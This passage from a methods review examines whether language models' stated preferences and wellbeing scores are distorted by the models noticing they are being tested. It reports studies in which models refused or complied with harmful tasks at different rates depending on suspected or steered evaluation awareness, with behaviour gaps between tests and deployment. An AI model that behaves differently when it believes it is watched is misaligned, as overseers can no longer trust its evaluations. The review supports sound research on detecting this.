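The second experiment used the Ryff scale, a wellbeing questionnaire with 42 statements on topics such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. Tagliabue and Dung adapted the statements for AI systems and presented each one in a fresh context. Because many other models had refused to answer such questions, the researchers tested the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama. They ran the whole questionnaire 20 times in its plain form and 20 times with each of five additions to the prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.

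The wording of the question stayed the same. Three additions told the model to put its reply in a code block, to end each sentence with a random mathematical symbol, or to add a flower emoji after every word. Another asked it to rate a dialogue between two anxious friends for publication, and the last told it to assume that it disliked cats. The table shows average total scores. Higher scores mean better reported wellbeing, and an asterisk marks a score that did not differ significantly from the plain version's.

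| Addition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Code block | 204 | 191 | 213* | 165* |
| Mathematical symbols | 194 | 172* | 194 | 173 |
| Flower emojis | 199 | 175 | too many refusals | 183 |
| Dialogue | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
| Dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Putting the answer in a code block raised Opus 4's score by 26 points, more than reading the anxious dialogue did. The standard deviation between runs was under 5 points. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scores don't track one stable welfare state.

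The researchers did find another kind of consistency. Within each version, the models' answers mostly agreed with one another, even though half of the statements are reverse-scored and no call had access to the others. The researchers suggest that this may require some stable internal reference point, and they compare the effect of the additions to turning a radio dial from one complete station to another.

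A model could also pass Tagliabue and Dung's test of coherence, at least in the plain version, simply by answering "neither agree nor disagree" to all 42 statements. Those answers would count as perfectly coherent because the test checks only that the ratings within a subscale don't vary too much. They would give a total score of 168, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Hermes 3 averaged within ten points of that. The averages don't prove that the models answered this way, because strong agreement with some statements and strong disagreement with others could produce the same totals. But Tagliabue and Dung warn that models trained to express uncertainty about their inner states may give artificially neutral answers.

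Because each statement had its own context, noticing repeated or reversed items can't explain either the coherence or the shifts. Recognising the questionnaire can't easily explain the shifts either, since every version used the same instructions and statements. Sonnet 3.7's score fell with the mathematical symbols and Hermes 3's fell with the dislike of cats, whereas one would expect a consistent move towards flattering answers if an odd request, such as the one for emojis, might have made the test more obvious. The questionnaire seems to be unstable for reasons that have little to do with noticing, and fresh contexts alone don't make it a reliable measure.

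### Whether stated preferences affect effort

Even if a model's choices are stable and the test didn't produce them, they might reflect only a disposition to answer such questions in a certain way. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence of a wider influence. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a statement about preferences, and the model gives up nothing by making it.

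*Do LLMs Have Desires?* first measured seven models' preferences with paired choices, then had the models write entries for invented competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. The entries were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair of texts, and the analysis counted only their unanimous verdicts.

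No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it preferred, on any of the four tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. The models could improve, since an appeal to use "maximum care and effort" raised quality on all four tasks. Describing the model as a "world-class" writer helped with essays and grant abstracts. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, such as research on biological weapons, the texts were worse overall, even excluding refusals.

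The post concludes that paired choices don't identify desires that motivate behaviour as human desires do. That seems right for this kind of behaviour, but the result may have another explanation. Developers train assistants to do good work whatever the cause, and a conscientious translator wouldn't translate better for pandas than for cockroaches. A preference could influence which task a model chooses without influencing how well it performs the task. The two findings are compatible because the post's main comparison varied only the outcome, whereas the rooms experiment let models choose what to read.

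A commenter on the post objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake, and so had no reason to work harder to save pandas. One of the researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models' reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

The reply only partly answers the objection. A model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons may hold back even when the scenario is obviously fictional, whereas a promise of rescued pandas would motivate it only if it thought the promise might be real. The models' reasoning is useful evidence, but models can suspect a test without saying so. The absence of extra effort is one of the results here that noticing could most easily explain, because a model would produce the same writing whether it disbelieved the promise or didn't want what was promised.

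## Checking whether awareness changes the results

A model can notice an experiment and still answer as it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. To find out whether noticing distorts a result, a researcher has to change how much the model notices, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers.

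It is easier to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the prompt may cause both the mention and the answer. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, gave six models 100 prompts from tests and 100 from real use. All six refused the test prompts more often than the real ones, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points. The models may have recognised the tests, or the test prompts may have asked for more harmful things. A harmful request can lead a model both to refuse and to suggest that it is being tested, without either causing the other. Similarly, a question about whom to save could produce both a remark about testing and an unusually cautious choice.

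### What a check has to estimate

Suppose again that a model chooses option A at a rate *p* when it responds only to the question and *q* when it responds to the design. If a manipulation raises the share of answers that respond to the design from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the observed rate changes by

$$(r_1 - r_0)(q - p)$$

For example, a manipulation might raise that share from 30% to 60% and the rate of choosing A from 69% to 78%. Dividing the 9-point change by the 30-point change gives 0.30, the difference between *q* and *p*. In the ordinary version of the experiment, the model responds to the design in 30% of its answers, so the bias is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

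This calculation works only if the manipulation changes how often the model responds to the design and affects the answers in no other way. The researcher also has to measure that change, and the model's remarks are a poor measure of it. If remarks rose by only 6 percentage points while the choice rate rose by 9, dividing 9 by 6 would give 1.5, which is impossible for a difference between two rates. Either the remarks would have missed some cases where the model noticed the design, or the manipulation would have changed the answers in some other way.

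The number of answers required depends on the size of the distortion. To distinguish a rate of 0.60 from one of 0.69 with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the usual 5% threshold, each arm of the experiment needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.69 \times 0.31)}{(0.69 - 0.60)^2} \approx 440$$

independent answers. A weaker manipulation needs many more. If it raises the share of affected answers only from 10% to 30%, the rates to distinguish are 0.63 and 0.69, and each arm needs about 970. Correlated answers add to the cost. With ten repeats per pair and a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, 440 independent answers correspond to about 2,420 actual ones.

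A null result also needs a margin of error. If two arms of 440 answers both give a rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −6.5 to +6.5 points. Narrowing it to 3 points either way would take about 2,050 independent answers per arm.

### The same items in fresh and shared contexts

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can present each item in a new context, ask the items one after another in a single conversation, or put them all in one prompt. A researcher can run the same items in all three formats and compare the choice rates for each item. Because answers within a conversation influence one another, the last two formats need many conversations, each with the items in its own random order.

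The comparison also needs a measure of how much answers vary when the questionnaire stays the same. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a Gemini model answered a 36-item questionnaire as 1,141 simulated people, with all the items in one call. It answered three times with the items in the same order and once with them shuffled separately for each person. Depending on the item, up to 14% of the simulated people changed their answer between passes in the same order, and up to 32% changed it when the order was random. Without the repeated passes, a reader might have attributed all the changes in the shuffled pass to the order.

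If a model answers differently in fresh and shared contexts, the context matters, but the model hasn't necessarily noticed the design. It may have copied an earlier answer letter, picked up a theme from neighbouring questions, or handled a long prompt less well. Researchers can help separate the effect of length by adding an arm in which the target question follows an equally long series of unrelated questions. If the arms give similar results, researchers can largely rule out distortion from seeing the other items, but not from recognising a famous dilemma or a test format.

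### Planted duplicates and near-duplicates

A researcher can test the effect of repetition itself by placing a copy of the target question earlier in the conversation. The comparison arm has a near-duplicate in the same place, which is a different question with the same layout and most of the same words. If the target is "Would you rather edit a poem or check a spreadsheet?", the near-duplicate could be "Would you rather edit a poem or check a calendar?" Another arm uses an unrelated question, such as which of two cities the model prefers.

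Comparing how often the model picks the poem in each arm shows whether repetition changes the average. To test whether the model sticks to its earlier answer, the researcher can choose that answer at random and write it into the conversation. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Earlier question | Picks the poem after an earlier "poem" | Picks the poem after the other answer | Difference |
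|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Near-duplicate | 66% | 55% | 11 points |

An earlier answer about poems shifts the later one by 11 points even when the two questions differ, so only the remaining 24 points come from repeating the exact question. In half of the conversations, the options should swap places between the earlier question and the target, so that copying the earlier letter isn't mistaken for choosing the same option again.

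Even those 24 points don't prove recognition, since a model could reproduce an answer from matching text without registering that someone has asked twice. The researcher could also vary the apparent reason for the repeat, for instance by having the user apologise for repeating the question by mistake in half of the conversations. A change in the answers would suggest that the model's interpretation matters. A model may also reject an answer written on its behalf, or treat the near-duplicate as the same question. Asking the model about each possibility in a separate call, after the main experiment, would show how common they are.

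### Stating the purpose

The simplest manipulation is to add a sentence telling the model that the exchange is an evaluation, or that it isn't. A neutral sentence of similar length serves as the control. The researcher can also tell the model opposite hypotheses in different groups of runs, as de Quidt and colleagues did with people, and measure how far apart the answers are. Bose used a similar design, with named and unnamed versions of classic experiments.

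The effect of such a sentence depends on the material. We can measure it roughly with the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to add a section sign when it recognised an evaluation. The table shows how often the sign appeared with and without a statement that the interaction was an evaluation.

| Material | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
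| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, real user requests | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks with tools | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Stating the purpose on exam questions or agentic scenarios hardly changed how often the sign of noticing appeared, so finding no change in behaviour there would reveal little about the effect of noticing. The same result on HarmBench would be much more informative. A preference study should measure how much stating the purpose changes the sign's frequency for each kind of question. Even a large change could partly reflect a learned response to the word "evaluation".

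Telling a model that it is being evaluated can also act as an instruction. Jonnalagadda used a notice stating that the exchange was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the reply, and that they would compare it with behaviour in deployment. A model could take the last claim as a request to behave as it would in deployment. It might become more cautious because of the audience or more compliant because of the comparison, and the overall result would not separate these effects.

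### A mediation result that did not replicate

Jonnalagadda's draft report covers 32,170 runs in three phases. In the first, eight models received 125 prompts from each of four areas: general knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. The notice produced no clear change in refusals compared with a neutral instruction in any of the 32 combinations of model and area.

Jonnalagadda then examined the written reasoning of four models. The notice made Qwen3-235B mention an evaluation more often, in 45% of runs instead of 7%. If these remarks lead to refusals, refusals should rise most on prompts where the notice makes a remark appear. To test this, Jonnalagadda compared those prompts with prompts that produced no remark under either instruction. The table gives the changes in refusal rate on safety prompts, in percentage points. The figures for prompts where a remark appeared can be calculated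 from the other two columns.

| Sample | A remark appeared | No remark either time | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | +24 | +2 | +22 (1 to 43) |
| Preregistered replication, new prompts | +20 | +22 | −2 (−18 to 14) |

The first sample seemed to show that remarks linked the notice to the refusals. Jonnalagadda therefore preregistered the analysis and repeated it on 200 new prompts, where the difference between prompts with a new remark and the comparison group vanished. Refusals on prompts with a new remark rose by about the same amount in both samples, but the result changed for the comparison group, which had only 62 prompts in the first sample. The original finding had also depended on which remarks counted as awareness. The same data had shown no such link under an earlier definition, which Jonnalagadda changed after checking the classifier against human labels.

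Even if the difference had replicated, it would not have shown that remarks cause refusals. The remarks were not randomly assigned, and the model produced both the remark and the refusal after reading the notice. An inclination to refuse could also have led the model to comment on the request.

The notice seemed to change behaviour even when the models made no remark, though in opposite directions for the two models. On safety prompts that produced no remark, Qwen3's refusals rose by 22 points in the replication, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 34 points, from 58% to 25%. But the first phase had found no average change for Claude on 125 safety prompts, with an interval from −10 to +13 points. The draft attributes the discrepancy partly to averaging over different kinds of task, but that can't explain why the first phase found no change on safety prompts alone. In the third phase, which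 used other prompts, the changes were in the same directions but smaller, at +5 points for Qwen3 and −7 for Claude, so the size of the effect remains unsettled. That phase also tested each of the notice's three claims separately, and none had a detectable effect.

### Rewriting prompts to look like real use

A researcher can also leave the purpose unstated and remove the signs of a test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* used a linear probe to score the realism of 371 role-playing prompts, then rewrote them to look more like ordinary use while preserving the task. The average realism score rose by 30%. In a judge model's comparison of replies to the two versions, honesty increased by 12.63% with the rewritten prompts and deception fell.

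This approach is closer to ordinary use than an announcement is. However, a rewrite can change the task as well as its appearance, and a probe that responds to layout will register a new layout as greater realism. One remedy is to add a control version of each prompt that is rewritten just as heavily but is no more realistic. Another is to also rewrite real requests to look like tests. If looking like a test affects the answers, this should shift them in the opposite direction.

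Preference questions are particularly hard to disguise without changing what they ask about. For example, "Which task would you rather do?" could be rewritten as a message from a user who has a poem to edit and a spreadsheet to check, and asks which the model wants to start with. The user then seems to have a stake in the answer, so a considerate assistant might choose whichever task looks more urgent. Before anyone looks at the model's choices, people who don't know the hypothesis should judge whether the two versions are still equivalent.

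### Steering test awareness up and down

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can leave the prompt unchanged and intervene inside the model. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this with three open models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*.

1. Write 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version mentions a plausible website or organisation, and the other an obviously invented one.
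2. Have another model mark passages in the reasoning that mention a test, and passages that deal only with the task.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two kinds of passage. The probes classified 93% to 95% of new passages correctly.
4. Find the 800 rows of the model's weights that point most nearly in the probe's "aware" direction. Add a multiple of that direction to raise awareness, or subtract one to lower it.

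They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had two versions, one naming a real institution and one naming an invented one. A model counted as carrying out a task if it filled in the tool call. The table shows these results beside the share of replies to the original requests whose reasoning mentioned a test.

| Model | Edit | Mentions a test | Carries out task, real name | Carries out task, invented name |
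|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Less aware | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | None | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | More aware | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Less aware | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| | None | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | More aware | 44.7% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Less aware | 0.9% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| | None | 11.7% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| | More aware | 27.9% | 27.5% | 40.2% |

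In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, harmful compliance rose and fell with awareness. Qwen3 complied far more often when the edit made it less aware, and about as often as before when the edit made it more aware. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that suspicion of a test had been reducing Qwen3's compliance. The edit that lowered awareness may instead have disturbed something else, since the researchers allowed it to be up to five times as strong as the edit that raised awareness. Their main results include no comparison with random edits of the same size.

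On the original requests and on HarmBench, the edits changed how often the models mentioned a test but did not significantly change how often they carried out the request. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the judge model missed subtle refusals in long replies. The effect on behaviour therefore appeared in only one set of tasks, which had an unusually clear-cut outcome.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an August 2026 study of six open-weight models, used a simpler method. The researchers derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluation, and added it to the activations during generation. They steered four of the models this way on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, trying many layers and up to ten nonzero strengths. A judge model then scored each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the steered model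 adapts its behaviour to a test).

At the best layer, steering towards evaluation raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty replies. Steering towards deployment did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero.

These figures show that the direction can make models talk about being tested, but the researchers measured only signs of awareness, not whether answers to the benchmark's questions changed. The largest gains also come from searching over layers and strengths, so they would probably be smaller on new prompts. The study compared its probe with random directions when classifying prompts, but not in its main steering results.

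### What else steering might change

A direction that raises awareness of tests may also affect refusal directly, or change how the model interprets the task. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, raising awareness also made the models more likely to treat a request as hypothetical. A model might become more likely to forge a transcript because it infers that nobody will use it, whether or not it infers that anyone is grading the reply.

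Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured the overlap between verbalized evaluation awareness and refusal. They identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their ordinary level. Across the models and benchmarks in their main experiments, models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs without this intervention and in at most 1.4% with it. Doing the same to 5,000 random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

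In QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals, even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test. The loss of written remarks about a test explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output along the model's refusal direction. Mentions of a test stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. Roughly half of the effect on refusal therefore came from changing refusal directly, and a researcher using an ordinary steering experiment would have attributed all of it to awareness.

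Making QwQ-32B less aware led it to refuse less often in Feng and colleagues' experiment, but to comply with harmful requests less often in Abdelnabi and Salem's. The tasks and methods differ, so these results aren't strictly contradictory, but neither supports a general rule about how awareness affects this model.

There may also be more than one kind of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning in which the model thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from reasoning in which it thinks the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often in the first case. When such thoughts were added to reasoning that had contained neither kind, compliance shifted in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 trials. An edit that increases both kinds of suspicion could therefore change many individual answers while leaving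 the average almost unchanged.

Random directions are an essential control because they can themselves change the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that in a story-writing experiment, a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds stricter controls, including directions built from shuffled labels and directions that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real directions do. All of its controls had effects close to zero, compared with an average gain of 0.124 for the real directions.

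Choice experiments also need to control for the answer letters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares the same steering vectors across answer formats. The vectors' average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answers and zero when the answers were reversed, which suggests that they were partly pushing towards a particular label. Researchers who steer a model on questions with options A and B should therefore assign each option to each letter equally often. According to research reviewed in *SteerCheck* (2026), steering vectors are also brittle when prompts change, so a vector built from safety prompts may not work on preference questions at all.

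A narrower intervention is to edit the model's written reasoning. Jonnalagadda recounts that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed sentences about evaluation in the reasoning of eight open-weight models. Their questions included moral dilemmas and political opinions, which are closer to preference data than harmful requests. Inserting the sentences had almost no effect on the answers, and removing them had a small effect. Results differed by at most 3.7 points between runs in which the model spontaneously mentioned evaluation and runs in which it didn't.

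This is the best evidence here that stated awareness may often not affect choices, but it doesn't cover unstated awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the reasoning of specially trained coding models until they detected no stated awareness. Behaviour in tests and in deployment still differed by 7 points in one model and 65 in another. Stated awareness may also matter more for other kinds of behaviour. Jonnalagadda cites research by Schoen and colleagues in which editing reasoning that stated awareness changed how often models took covert actions.

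### When hiding the design causes the distortion

So far, the aim has been to keep the model from responding to the experiment's design. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that hiding the design can itself bias the results when a model simulates human participants.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a drink's price affects sales, and asks a model in separate calls whether a customer would buy it at $2, $5 or $8. In an experiment with people, everything else about the shop stays the same. The model has no real shop to refer to, so it has to fill in the details, and a high price suggests an expensive shop. Changing the drink's price therefore also changes what the model assumes other drinks cost.

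A simple model shows how large the error can become. Let *d* be the drink's price and *u* the price of its competitors, and let the log-odds of buying be

$$a - \beta d + \gamma u$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive. With competitors' prices fixed, each extra dollar lowers the log-odds by $\beta$. If the model instead assumes that competitors' prices rise in proportion, so that $u = \kappa d$, the log-odds become

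$$a - (\beta - \gamma\kappa)d$$

Customers now appear less sensitive to price than they are. If $\gamma\kappa$ is larger than $\beta$, sales even seem to rise with the price.

Gui and Toubia found signs of this in GPT-4o mini. They used 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked the model to fill in missing details, higher current prices led it to report higher past prices and competitors' prices. They then asked it whether the customer would buy, 50 times for each product and price, and put similar questions to about 1,000 people. People bought less as prices rose, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

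Adding detail to the prompt solved only part of the problem. Describing the customer's age, income and other traits improved the predictions up to a point, after which more traits made them worse. When the prompt gave a fixed price for a competing drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than that drink. Mentioning the competitor's price made them give it too much weight, whereas real shoppers are less attentive and care about other things.

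Gui and Toubia attribute the difficulty to an ambiguity. "The product costs $5" could be an observation about a shop or a price set by an experimenter, and the right prediction depends on which it is. They address this by telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer whose behaviour it is predicting sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation.

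Disclosure improved predictions for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted purchase rate fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Training the model on the human data reduced the error further, to 0.134 without disclosure and 0.113 with disclosure in both training and testing. Adding irrelevant Amazon purchase records to the training data raised the error to 0.233 without disclosure, but only to 0.120 with it.

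It is uncertain how much of the benefit came from disclosure alone, because the prompt with disclosure also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. A further arm with the expert role but no mention of randomisation would separate the effects of the two changes.

Telling the model the study's design suits questions about what other people would do, because it helps the model answer the right question and researchers can check its predictions against human data. When the questions are about the model's own preferences, disclosing the hypothesis suggests which answer the researcher expects, and researchers have no human results with which to check whether the answers have improved.

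In a preference study, a model asked whether it would rather write a text for ten readers or for ten million may assume that the larger audience comes with a more important or more difficult task. The researcher can tell the model that the audience sizes were assigned at random and that the tasks are otherwise identical, without revealing which choice the study expects. Running the questions with and without this explanation would show whether the assumption affects the model's choices.

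### A procedure for preference studies

The cheapest checks come first, and any that don't apply to the study's claim can be left out.

1. Decide what the study will claim and how large a distortion would overturn it. Use that size to calculate the number of independent answers. Register the comparisons and exclusion rules before collecting data.
2. Run the main study in fresh contexts, with the options in both orders and no stored conversation or notes file. Where the question allows it, match the options for how desirable they sound.
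3. Repeat part of the study unchanged to measure ordinary variation.
4. In separate calls, show the model the materials and ask what they are for. Start with an open question, and only then ask about particular studies.
5. Add versions that state the purpose, state the opposite expectation, or contain a neutral sentence. Measure how much each one changes recognition for every kind of question.
6. Rewrite some questions to look like real use, and others just as heavily without that aim. Have people check that the meaning is unchanged.
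7. If the study needs a shared context, compare it with the fresh one and plant duplicates and near-duplicates. Treat each conversation as one unit, and analyse the first answers separately.
8. If the model's parameters are available, steer it in both directions at several strengths, with random directions as controls. Check that it still answers ordinary questions correctly.
9. Repeat any apparent distortion on new items before explaining it.

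The report should give the exact prompts, model version, temperature and context design, along with the number of items, conversations and answers in each arm. It should state the choice rate in every arm and the differences between arms, including those close to zero, with their confidence intervals. It should count refusals and unreadable replies separately in each arm. It should also explain how the researcher measured recognition and how much each manipulation changed it.

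The confidence interval determines how strong a claim the data support. If a model chooses an option 55% of the time and the checks can rule out only shifts of more than 6.5 points, the study hasn't established which option it prefers.
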